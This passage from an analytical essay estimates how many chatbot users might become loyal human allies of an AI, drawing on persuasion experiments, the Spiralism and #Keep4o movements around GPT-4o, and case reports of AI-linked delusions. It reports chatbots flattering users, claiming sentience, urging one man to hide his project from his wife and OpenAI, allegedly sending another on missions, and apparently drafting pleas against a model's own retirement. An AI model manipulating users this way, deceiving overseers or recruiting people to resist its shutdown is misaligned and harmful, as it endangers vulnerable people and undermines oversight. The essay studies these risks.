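None of these rates measures willingness to help an AI. The strict estimate of AI psychosis happens to match the usual slogan's one in 100,000, but it counts newly ill people, and nobody asked whether they would help a chatbot.

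The rates do help estimate the first fraction in the chain, the share of users who are susceptible. The two worked cases assumed one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and OpenAI's attachment figure is somewhat higher than either. For the share to be as low as one in 10,000, only one in 15 of the attached users could be susceptible. For one in 100,000, it would be one in 150, which seems low for people whose attachment to a chatbot is already damaging the rest of their lives. Even if two-thirds of those users were false alarms, it would be one in 50 of the remainder. So the slogan's share is, if anything, too small for people who merely feel loyal, though it may still be far too large for people who would act on that loyalty.

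### The same percentage as different headcounts

The number of people a percentage represents depends on which count of users it is applied to. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a warm and flattering manner, and mentioned that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, converted this into about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. Applying the same 0.1% to the 800 million weekly users gives 800,000.

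The number of daily users is also uncertain. Lopez's calculation used 190 million, which gives 190,000 people. All three estimates come from the same statement by OpenAI, and the highest is eight times the lowest.

The percentage can also understate the model's appeal. After August 2025, OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to paying customers, so most of the people in the denominator couldn't have chosen it. If about one user in twelve was paying, as in December 2026, then 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of those who had the option. The 1.2% figure is the better measure of how strongly GPT-4o appealed to people who could have it, while the 0.1% is useful for estimating how many people were using it. Neither figure measures how many were devoted to it, since some people may simply have liked the way it wrote.

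### What persuasion experiments found

Logs can't show whether a chatbot changed anybody, because a person devoted to ChatGPT might have been just as devoted to a guru or an online game. Experiments can show this, because researchers decide at random who talks to the chatbot.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of experiments, which compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

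AI moved people about 14 points compared with the control group. Members of the public moved them 5 points, professional canvassers 7, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

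The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Making many factual claims is an effective way to argue about policy, but it is less clear that it makes people loyal to a companion.

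Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to do something. Participants in their last experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave 21 pence more on average than the control group. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity, gave about 7 pence more, so the AI's effect was about three times as large. But donating cost participants at most a pound they had just earned, and hardly anyone objects to the cause. People who would donate under these conditions may not agree to a larger request, such as signing a lease for a chatbot.

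The effects also faded. Five to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from about 13 points to 2. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Both worked cases assume that half of the willing and skilled people are still reliable months later, which would be far too high if loyalty to an AI faded as fast. Loyalty may not fade that fast, though, because a single conversation is a poor model for an attachment built through daily conversations.

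Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit through an argument, which chatbot users normally haven't. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

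Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have an open debate. The covert effect might be small because people resisted the arguments or because they rarely talked to the chatbot about economic policy.

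The result makes it less plausible that an AI could slowly win over large numbers of people who came to it for recipes and spreadsheets. It is weaker evidence about the users who matter most to the small-share argument, such as those who keep asking a chatbot about its inner life. They have chosen the subject themselves, and more closely resemble the group that had the open conversation.

Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power found in these studies has not appeared in the real world, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies could be using it. This is a strong argument against AI changing public opinion on a large scale, since somebody ought to have noticed. It does not rule out a small following, because 10,000 devoted people among a billion users would be too few to affect an election or show up in an opinion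 poll.

### Why a few thousand participants are too few

An average can hide a small group of people who react very differently. If one participant in 1,000 moved the full length of a 100-point scale and nobody else moved, the average would rise by only 0.1 points. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect an effect that small, because their error margins are around 1.5 points either way.

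The researchers could instead look for the unusual people directly, but they would need a very large sample. Suppose that none of the 3,160 participants in the eight-week experiment had become devoted to the chatbot. (The researchers were measuring political views, so this is a hypothetical.) If the true share of people who become devoted is p, the chance of finding none among n participants is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with finding none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

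(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,160 participants, it gives an upper limit of just under one in 1,000, so there could still be almost 950,000 such people in a billion. The limit should be higher, because only some of the participants had the covertly persuasive chatbot. If a third did, the limit rises to about one in 350, or 2.8 million people in a billion.

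If the true share were one in 1,000, as in the high worked case, the chance of finding nobody among all 3,160 participants would be about 4%, so finding nobody would be some evidence against that case. The chance would be 73% if the share were one in 10,000, as in the low case, and 97% if it were one in 100,000.

Researchers would need to study about 300,000 people and find no devotees to rule out a share of one in 100,000. The participants would also have to resemble the chatbot's users. Paid survey samples may include few people who talk to a chatbot for four hours a night, and participants have little time to grow attached during a 14-minute conversation about policy.

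AI companies have enough users to give two versions of a model to random groups of several million people and compare how many in each group became heavily attached. That would show how much the model itself contributes to attachment, which the published logs and the small experiments can't show. It still wouldn't show how many of the attached users would take a risk for the AI.

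## Observation of communities: the users who organised around GPT-4o

OpenAI accidentally came close to making that comparison. In less than a year it updated GPT-4o several times, withdrew it, brought it back and withdrew it again, and each time some users reacted in public. Users weren't randomly assigned, but this is still the nearest thing to a natural test of the small-share claim, because hundreds of millions of people could talk to one unusually likeable chatbot and outsiders can roughly count those who then did something for it.

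### What happened to GPT-4o, and when

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The first Spiral persona that Lopez knows of dates from that November, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Verge. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* she describes a trickle of cases in early 2025 and then a burst at the start of April. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March and gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats on 10 April. On 25 April it released another update, which it withdrew after four days because the update had made the model too flattering.

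SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech article, dates the outbreak to just after the 25 April update. Lopez dates its start about three weeks earlier and suspects the March update. Users often credited the memory feature, but that also arrived after the outbreak had begun. SMARTmania mentions that memory reached Europe late, so comparing European and American accounts, which Lopez's post doesn't do, might separate its effect from that of the updates.

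On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model as an option for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, as Fortune (2026) reported, and it did so.

The dates suggest that the model itself made a difference. ChatGPT's users in April were mostly the same people as in March, so a sudden burst of cases points to a change in the product. Lopez later tested this by asking several versions of GPT-4o the same question ten times each. Știrile ProTV reports that mentions of spirals rose tenfold from the earlier versions to the later ones. The test was small and covered only one symbol, but no users took part, so their moods and interests can't explain the increase.

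### What the personas asked people to do

Lopez gathered her cases without AI tools, by reading through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. The cases tended to follow the same course. A user would announce that their ChatGPT had "awakened" and post a long manifesto in the chatbot's words. They then posted less about their earlier interests, and before long nearly everything they posted was about the AI or written by it.

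The chatbots' requests were also similar. Users circulated short prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, and saved descriptions of their own chatbot's persona so they could recreate it later. They set up forums, Discord servers and websites. They published treatises, some intended for future models' training data, and campaigned for AI rights, the activity Lopez minds least.

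*Parasitic AI*, an article Lopez wrote for the non-profit CivAI in March 2026, reports that about 30% of the cases led to a project of some kind. She considers this high, given how much work a project takes. But everyone in her collection had posted publicly about their persona, so the rate is probably much lower among people who kept theirs private.

The projects mainly took up people's time. Some users spent months on them and some put up with ridicule, but running a forum about machine consciousness doesn't put anyone's job or savings at risk. A few personas produced plans for replacing present-day civilisation, which Lopez found very silly and not seriously meant to work.

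Some users also passed coded messages between their chatbots, presumably without knowing their contents. Lopez decoded one exchange and found rules against violence and a plan to attract volunteers through social media. The plan was unimpressive, but the users' behaviour is more worrying, because they passed on messages for a chatbot without checking what the messages were for.

### How many people that was

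Lopez estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that autumn, so this would be one user in 80,000. If 30% of those users started a project, that would be 3,000 people, or about one user in 267,000. ChatGPT had fewer users in the spring, when the boom began, so the true shares would be somewhat higher.

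The figure of one in 80,000 is a rough guess, so its closeness to the usual slogan's one in 100,000 doesn't confirm the slogan. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes* presents the 10,000 as cases that Lopez had counted, but in September 2025 she had recorded 115. She knew of many more that she hadn't written down, and she had searched only about half of the Reddit forums in one directory. In the comments under her post, she estimated the total at between 2,000 and tens of thousands, but didn't show how she got that range from 115.

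The real number could be far higher, because Lopez could find only people who post. One commenter noted that most people write little or nothing online, and reckoned that if this is also true of people with a Spiral persona, more than a million could have one. Lopez replied that perhaps 30% of the accounts were new, which suggests that some people started posting because of their persona, although she couldn't tell whether they had had earlier accounts. The estimate depends heavily on the share of affected people who post. 10,000 visible cases would imply a million people if one in 100 posts, but 20,000 if half do.

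Lopez's search also relied on a distinctive vocabulary of spirals, flames and recursion, so it would miss anyone just as devoted to a chatbot that never used those words. Pollak's *Spiralware* treats cases like these as the extreme end of a much broader search for meaning through AI.

The number may also be too high. One enthusiast may post on Reddit, Substack and Discord, or keep a separate account for each persona. Some people are presumably playing a role. A chatbot can write a manifesto in seconds, so a long, solemn post is poor evidence that the person who posted it is serious.

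*An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026) discusses a *Harper's* report by Sam Kestenbaum on Americans who use ChatGPT to contact spirits. They think the spirits were always there and that a chatbot reaches them as a Ouija board does, only faster. They don't believe the machine is alive. Their posts might be hard to tell from those of Lopez's users, but these users are not loyal to an AI.

Despite these doubts, the figures give a rough idea of how often attachment leads to action. OpenAI's rate of 0.15% implied 1.2 million heavily attached users a week in the autumn of 2025, or 120 for every Spiral case on Lopez's estimate. If all of her cases came from that group, fewer than 1% of attached users became visible followers of this kind. Many of the others may have been attached to chatbots that never asked them for anything.

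The chain from the second section also applies to the 3,000 people with projects. If all of them would have made a real sacrifice, which is a generous assumption, the skill and reliability fractions from the two worked cases leave between 3 and 15 useful allies, or about 750 if the AI only needs people who can sign a lease. These numbers are well above the single ally of the low case, but the 3 to 15 skilled allies are far fewer than the 1,500 of the high case.

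### Preachers without a congregation

Few of these people persuaded anyone else. SMARTmania describes many of the accounts as writing for an audience of one, and Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, notes that many drew little or no response. Ordinary Reddit forums soon shut the posts down, and the believers often set up their own forums as a result. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, citing *Rolling Stone*, describes more activity, with believers working together to spread the message. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a small group can be very active without attracting anyone else.

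The chatbots may have contributed to the shortage of followers by offering users the role of leader. According to Știrile ProTV, they urged users to found a community and become its spiritual leader, and one account told a forum that everyone posting there was a leader.

If each follower recruited more than one other, even a few hundred could become a mass movement, however small a share of users they were at the start. There is little sign of this among GPT-4o's followers. Most of the cases Lopez studied arose in people's own conversations with a chatbot, and the prompts that believers shared didn't always work for others. The number of followers seems to have depended on how many people were talking to GPT-4o, and hardly at all on how hard existing followers tried to recruit.

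Activity also fell once GPT-4o was gone. Lopez wrote for CivAI in March 2026 that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals after August 2025. TechRepublic reports another sharp drop after the model's final retirement in February 2026, but also reports that Lopez said about half of her original accounts were still active. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless Lopez was repeating her earlier count, in which case the current share is probably below half.

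Half the users were still posting after some months, which happens to match the reliability fraction in both worked cases. But an ally has to do more than keep posting. Some of the people who stopped had caught their persona in a blatant lie, and one changed their mind after a challenge from a rival company's model. A few published apologies, and someone who might confess on Reddit is a poor choice for work that has to stay secret.

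### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The #Keep4o protest of August 2025 involved more people than Spiralism and was less mystical. Phonandroid reports that a Change.org petition collected 23,892 signatures and that some users demonstrated outside OpenAI's offices. It adds that a direct link between the protest and Spiralism is hard to draw.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, examined what the protesters wrote in 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts showed relational attachment, meaning that the writer treated GPT-4o as a friend or companion. About 13% showed practical dependence, usually for work, and 6% showed both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the themes.

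About a third of the posts gave one of these two reasons, and four-fifths of those mentioned attachment. But these are shares of posts, and only 381 accounts wrote them all, averaging nearly four each. A small number of grieving people could have written most of the posts that mentioned attachment. Lai also warns that people on social media write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage. So we can't treat the 27% as the share of protesters who loved GPT-4o, let alone the share of all its users who did.

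Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into collective protest. Posts that described the change as coercive more often used the language of rights. In the methods section, Lai treats this as an association, not proof of a cause. The association may be unsurprising, because people who complain that a company took away their choice will naturally talk about rights.

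When the protesters spoke of rights, they meant their own right to be consulted and to pick the model they paid for, whereas the Spiral manifestos demanded rights for the AI. By that standard, a good part of #Keep4o was a customer complaint. Lai compares it with the Reddit blackouts and #DeleteFacebook, in which people fought changes to a service without thinking that the service had feelings. But #Keep4o also shared some of the grief seen among users of Replika, a companion app that removed its erotic role play in 2023. Lai cites research in which those users described the change as the death of their companion.

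Often the same person expressed both attachment to GPT-4o and a customer's dissatisfaction at losing it. One user in Lai's sample called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and complained that losing it without notice hurt that business. After the 2026 retirement, Gizmodo quoted another user who had suffered an "emotional and creative collapse". It may be impossible to sort such people into loyal friends and dissatisfied customers.

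One way to tell whether these users objected as customers or as friends would be to ask what would have satisfied them. A customer should be content with a new model that is just as warm, while a friend would still want the old one back. According to Fortune, part of the objection in 2026 was that GPT-5.2 seemed cold, which a better imitation of GPT-4o might have fixed. But on the forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, people mourned particular partners by name.

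An OpenAI employee noticed that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking him to bring it back, and called this "hair raising". Lopez, who recounts this for CivAI, at first thought the model had hit on such a successful tactic by luck, but is no longer sure. The messages don't show whether the idea came from GPT-4o or its users. People who used GPT-4o for all their writing would have used it for these messages too, and anyone who asked it for a moving plea would have received one in its usual style.

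The table compares the groups by size, using 800 million weekly users throughout.

| Group | Number | Share of users | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral cases that Lopez had recorded | 115 | 1 in 7 million | Posted publicly about a persona |
| Accounts in Lai's sample | 381 | 1 in 2.1 million | Posted in English on X within nine days |
| Spiral cases, Lopez's low estimate | 2,000 | 1 in 400,000 | Had a Spiral persona |
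| Spiral cases with a project | about 3,000 | 1 in 267,000 | Ran a forum, wrote a manifesto or similar |
| Spiral cases, the widely reported estimate | about 10,000 | 1 in 80,000 | Had a Spiral persona |
| Signatures on the petition | 23,892 | 1 in 33,500 | Signed a web page |

Signing a petition is one of the smallest things a follower can do, yet there was only one signature for every 33,500 users. A fairer comparison might be with the people who used GPT-4o every day in early 2026. They numbered between 100,000 and 800,000, depending on how one reads OpenAI's 0.1%, so the signatures equal between 3% and 24% of that group. Not every signer was a daily user, but people who depended on the model may have been fairly commonly willing to do something small for it.

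The campaign worked once and then failed. In 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning, angered paying customers, and restored it within days. By 2026 the company had given notice and few people still used the model, and it went ahead with the removal despite another wave of protest. Two decisions are not much to generalise from, but they fit the idea that a small following can sway a company that loses little by giving in. They are weak evidence about what would happen if a developer wanted to switch off an AI because it was dangerous. The developer would have a much stronger reason to refuse, and people who only wanted their old chatbot back might not care to defend a dangerous AI.

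### Parasites, altruists or an echo

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms the user and leads to more personas like it. She believes most of the cases qualify, mainly because the chatbots encouraged false beliefs. This is her own judgement of the accounts she read. She did not interview users or examine their beliefs in detail, partly because she didn't want to draw hostile attention to them.

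The commenter who saw misguided altruism in the users compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that described believers as carriers of an infectious text and never mentioned what the text claims. Lopez thought that a sense of importance the chatbot had given them also moved many users, along with altruism. Another commenter suspected that the self-importance came first and the chatbot only reinforced it.

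These motives would probably produce different kinds of ally. Someone who sincerely believes that a mind is in danger might make real sacrifices to protect it, but would have reason to refuse if the next request meant hurting people. Someone who mainly enjoys being chosen could lose interest if no one follows them. The posts alone rarely show which motive the writer had.

A more skeptical view is that the models were echoing their users. *Spiralism* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the psychiatrist Joe Pierre doubts that this is a real religion or cult. Pierre points to the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to see understanding in a computer's replies, named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. He thinks users put nonsense in and got it back. Lopez's own material gives this some support, since the few personas that opposed the Spiral seemed to be copying their user's opinion. One of her readers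 also pasted the output of a New Age gibberish generator into two models, and both replied with more mysticism.

So many strangers ended up with the same symbols that the models can't simply have been echoing each user. Some users were upset to find their private revelations on other people's pages and concluded that somebody had stolen them. Lopez has also produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, according to TechRepublic. That model's training data ended in August 2024, before the first known case, so it can't have learned the spirals from believers' posts. Users may have supplied the interest in hidden truths, but the particular doctrine seems to have come from the models. The models need not have had a common goal, because they learn from much the same text and could easily share a habit.

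It is also unclear what the followers were loyal to. Most of the cases began with GPT-4o, but users moved their personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, often at the chatbot's suggestion. They were devoted to a character that several companies' models could play. A model with plans of its own could use these people only while it was playing that character, and they might take the character to a competitor's model the next day.

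## Case reports: are those who respond too unstable to rely on?

It is hard to tell from a forum post whether its writer was ill, had a job, or recovered later. We can learn more from interviews, court records and medical reports. Critics of the small-share argument find support in these sources for their objection that the users who respond tend to be unstable.

The objection is that some states of mind make a person much easier to win over but also less reliable. An isolated person has nobody to contradict the chatbot, and a person in a manic episode may already believe they have a mission. But people in these states tend to behave erratically, alarm their relatives, and recover or collapse within weeks, so they would be bad at any task that takes patience or secrecy.

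If this is right, the people most willing to help are the least reliable, and an estimate that ignores the connection will be too high. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 susceptible users are in crisis, and that 30% of them would make real sacrifices to help but only 5% would stay reliable for months. Of the 100 stable users, 1% would make such sacrifices and 80% would stay reliable. Multiplying the two rates within each group gives about 14 lasting helpers, nearly all of them in crisis. Multiplying the averages for all 1,000 users (27.1% willing and 12.5% reliable) would give 34. With these invented figures, the objection cuts the estimate by more than half, but some helpers remain.

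### Four men and their chatbots

*They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* (Gold, CNN, 2025) describes James (his middle name), a married father from upstate New York who works in technology. He began discussing the nature of AI with ChatGPT in May 2025. He was shocked when it drew on their earlier chats, because he didn't know that OpenAI had expanded its memory. He concluded that it was sentient and that he had to free it.

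ChatGPT told one man what computer equipment to buy and gave him commands to paste into it. He had told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, and ChatGPT praised the story because it "buys us time". According to KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he spent $900 and tried to hide the project from OpenAI too, in case the company shut the chatbot down, even though he was planning it in conversations that ran on OpenAI's servers.

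The episode lasted nine weeks and ended when James read a *New York Times* article about another user, Allan Brooks, and recognised himself in it. When he sent the article to his friends, they replied with sympathy. They had known he was excited about an AI project, but not how far it had gone. The computer he had built was, in his words, "very slightly cool", and nothing like the conscious companion he had imagined.

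James is a difficult case for the critics. He had money, a job and a basement, and he misled his wife about the project for weeks. He was close to being a useful ally, but he proved unreliable when a single newspaper article changed his mind.

Brooks's case fits the objection better. He is a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, and his episode also began in May 2025, with a question about the number pi. ChatGPT convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption, and that he had made the chatbot sentient. It told him to warn the authorities, suggested Canada's cyber security centre and the US National Security Agency, and found academics for him to contact. He barely slept, ate irregularly, and phoned and wrote to officials who never answered.

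After about three weeks, Brooks described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which eventually told him it was impossible. He then confronted ChatGPT, which said after a few attempts that none of it was real. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is now suing OpenAI. He also helps run a support group called the Human Line Project. If an AI had hoped to use him, it would have attracted unwanted publicity for three weeks and turned him into a determined public critic.

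Both men report no history of psychosis, though James takes a low dose of an antidepressant. If that is true, Brooks became sleepless and frantic only during the conversations. The objection could still apply to people who were stable at the start. If believing a chatbot's story tends to make healthy people unwell, choosing healthy people wouldn't help an AI much.

Jaswant Singh Chail was much more seriously ill, and he kept a dangerous plan secret for longer than James kept his. Police arrested him, aged 19, on Christmas Day 2021 in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he was there to kill the Queen. He had been exchanging messages for the previous 23 days with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "that's very wise", according to The Journal's court report.

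Sarai didn't give Chail the idea. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, the judge (Hilliard, 2023) found that Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, when he was not psychotic. Chail had bought the crossbow about three weeks before he joined Replika. Sarai later assured him that it would be all right to attack earlier than planned, but it had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted that account. The chatbot therefore both encouraged the attack and helped to end it, which suggests that an agreeable companion is a poor means of directing anyone.

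Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought that Chail had been psychotic, and the third disagreed. Hilliard concluded that he was psychotic by Christmas and might have been since September. During those months Chail practised with the crossbow, had it sent to a workplace instead of his home, and told his family that he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. But minutes before his arrest, he sent a video announcing his plan to about 30 people. RTÉ's *Man jailed for nine years for threatening to kill queen with crossbow* reports that he received a nine-year sentence, which began in a psychiatric hospital. His case is evidence that a person can lose touch with reality and still plan and deceive for months.

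The last case comes from a 2026 lawsuit against Google over events in the autumn of 2025, so the details are one family's allegations. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Gemini on 12 August for shopping, travel planning and writing. According to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, his family says in the complaint that he had no mental health problems at the time and had worked in his father's business for nearly 20 years. They allege that Gemini then adopted a persona he hadn't asked for and called him its husband and king. By late September he was allegedly carrying out missions to "liberate" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

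The suit alleges that on 29 September he went to an area near Miami's airport with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. No truck appeared, and he killed himself a few days later (Fortune, 2026). If the allegations are accurate, a man with a long record of steady work was willing to risk violence for a chatbot after about seven weeks. He went where it sent him, and the mission failed because the truck didn't exist. But he was also in a crisis that ended in his death within days, the kind of collapse critics expect.

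### What chatbots told 19 delusional users

Individual stories depend on what people remember and choose to tell. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study led from Stanford University, instead uses the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, provided by them or their relatives. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had an AI model label every message.

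By this count, the chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Conversations tended to continue longer after a claim of sentience, and more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The researchers treat these as correlations, since people who are already absorbed may talk longer and raise these subjects more often.

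The percentages are rough. Human raters who checked a sample agreed with only about 61% of the labels the model had applied, so the true share of sentience claims could be much lower. One person also supplied 31% of all the messages, averaging about 200 a day (counting the chatbot's replies) for 19 months.

The researchers' summaries of what users did are more useful for judging those users as allies. Two users felt they had to report their discoveries to authorities. One tried to create a church, and another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees had to die, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Hardly any of this would have helped an AI, and some of it would have drawn police attention.

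Many users worked to protect their chatbot, though. Users commonly feared that the company would erase it, and they wrote elaborate rituals and coded messages to carry its personality from one conversation to the next. One user stayed even after accusing the chatbot of lying, because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back". A moderator of the Human Line told NPR, in the report that KIOS carried, that some people who have recently recovered still speak of their chatbot with reverence. Recovery from a delusion doesn't always end the attachment, so counting only the weeks of delusion may underestimate how long loyalty lasts.

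### Who was already unwell

Lopez named mental illness, heavy drug use and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors of who acquired a Spiral persona, although she also found successful developers who had acquired one. In Scott Alexander's survey, 19 of the 60 people with AI psychosis had a prior psychotic illness, roughly 9 to 21 times the share in the general population.

This is strong evidence of selection, but Alexander was looking for psychosis, and people who have been psychotic before are more likely to become psychotic again. The ratio could be much lower among people who grow loyal to a chatbot without becoming psychotic.

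Michael Lines is the type of user critics have in mind. International Business Times' *Man Sues OpenAI After Claiming ChatGPT Fueled Belief He Was Jesus* reports that he had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder before the worst of his conversations with ChatGPT. In February 2025, during a manic episode, he got into an altercation on a flight and airline staff removed him by force. His lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT called the incident a "special summons". He came to believe that the chatbot was Jesus or God, but his instability made him a poor choice for discreet work.

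Other people became just as conspicuous without such a history. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, and his doctors found no physical disorder or drug use. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. He wrote to several politicians and then entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

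This case is better evidence than the lawsuits are that a healthy person can be affected, because psychiatrists examined the patient, while plaintiffs have a reason to stress that they were well before they used the product. But doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

Selection for instability would have to be extreme to defeat the small-share argument by itself. If 90% of susceptible users were too unstable to be of any use, the remaining 10% would still be 10,000 people in the low worked case and 100,000 in the high one. That tenfold reduction is smaller than the 30-fold range in the guesses about willingness. The objection is stronger if the stable 10% are also much less willing to make sacrifices, as in the example of the 1,000 users, but nobody has measured that.

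### Lone attackers and members of groups

Researchers have studied a similar question about terrorists for decades. In *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022) combined 73 samples totalling 13,648 people. In the studies that reported diagnoses, about 17% of the terrorists had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with an estimated 29% of the general population. They conclude that terrorists as a whole are not unusually likely to have a mental disorder, although they rated every study as having a high risk of bias.

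People who attack alone may be an exception. In *Mental Health Disorders and the Terrorist*, Corner, Gill and Mason (2016) investigated whether selection affects who becomes a terrorist recruit. Over 40% of the 153 people they studied who had acted alone or in pairs had a diagnosed mental disorder, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Slides from the Australian National University list two earlier comparisons. In one, 22% of lone terrorists had a disorder, compared with 8.1% of group members. In the other, which covered the American far right, the figures were 40.4% and 7.6%.

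A likely explanation is that organisations screen recruits. A group that depends on secrecy has good reason to reject someone who seems unpredictable, and its members can watch a newcomer for months before trusting him. But disorder may make people less inclined to join groups or less able to get along in them, and journalists may look harder for signs of illness in a man who acted alone. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that reports from the media and bystanders may inflate the recorded rates of disorder. Sarma and colleagues point out that relying on press and court reports could also make the rates too low, if nobody thought a disorder relevant enough to mention.

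If screening is the explanation, it supports the critics, because a chatbot's users have no comrades to assess them. Its followers would probably resemble lone attackers more than members of an organisation. An AI could try to assess its users itself, but it would face the false-positive problem that Herley described for scammers.

The same figures also weaken the critics' argument, because more than half of the 153 people in the sample had no diagnosed disorder, and those who had one still carried out or attempted an attack. However, the sample includes only people who got far enough to be recorded, and nobody knows how many others with similar disorders wanted to act but never managed to organise themselves.

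### Cases that never become news

The record of chatbot cases is selective too. The Stanford team's recruitment page, SPIRALS, asks visitors whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. Someone devoted to a chatbot and content with it would be unlikely to respond. The Human Line began similarly, when its co-founder Etienne Brisson searched Reddit for people with stories like that of a relative who had been in hospital, and wrote to about 25 of them. About ten answered, and six of their stories involved a death or a hospital stay.

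A crisis leaves records because somebody calls an ambulance, the police or a lawyer, but quiet loyalty leaves almost none. James's friends noticed nothing alarming for nine weeks, and the public knows about him only because he recovered after reading the article about Brooks and chose to talk. So unstable people almost certainly make up a larger share of case reports than of all susceptible users. Nobody knows how much larger, and the argument doesn't justify adding any number of calm, capable, unseen followers to the count.

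Loyalty also looks brief in these reports. The episodes of Brooks, Gavalas, the thesis student and James lasted about three, seven, eight and nine weeks. If loyalty lasts eight weeks on average and people drop out at a constant rate, e^(−26/8), or about 4%, would still be loyal after 26 weeks, instead of the 50% in the worked cases. The high case would fall from 1,500 allies to about 120, and the low case from one to less than a tenth of one. But people usually tell their story after it has ended, so this average leaves out anyone still loyal after two years. By comparison, half of the Spiral accounts were still posting after some months.

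News coverage may shorten episodes, and each publicized case could make it harder for an AI to keep the next user. Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, talked to a character in the chatbot Grok for up to five hours a day after his cat died in August 2025. It told him that it had become conscious and that people were coming to kill him, and he armed himself with a knife and a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *Grok told him he was in danger. He got ready for ‘war’*. He began to recover after reading about people with similar experiences, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. Like James, he was helped by a stranger's story after his own doubts had not been enough.

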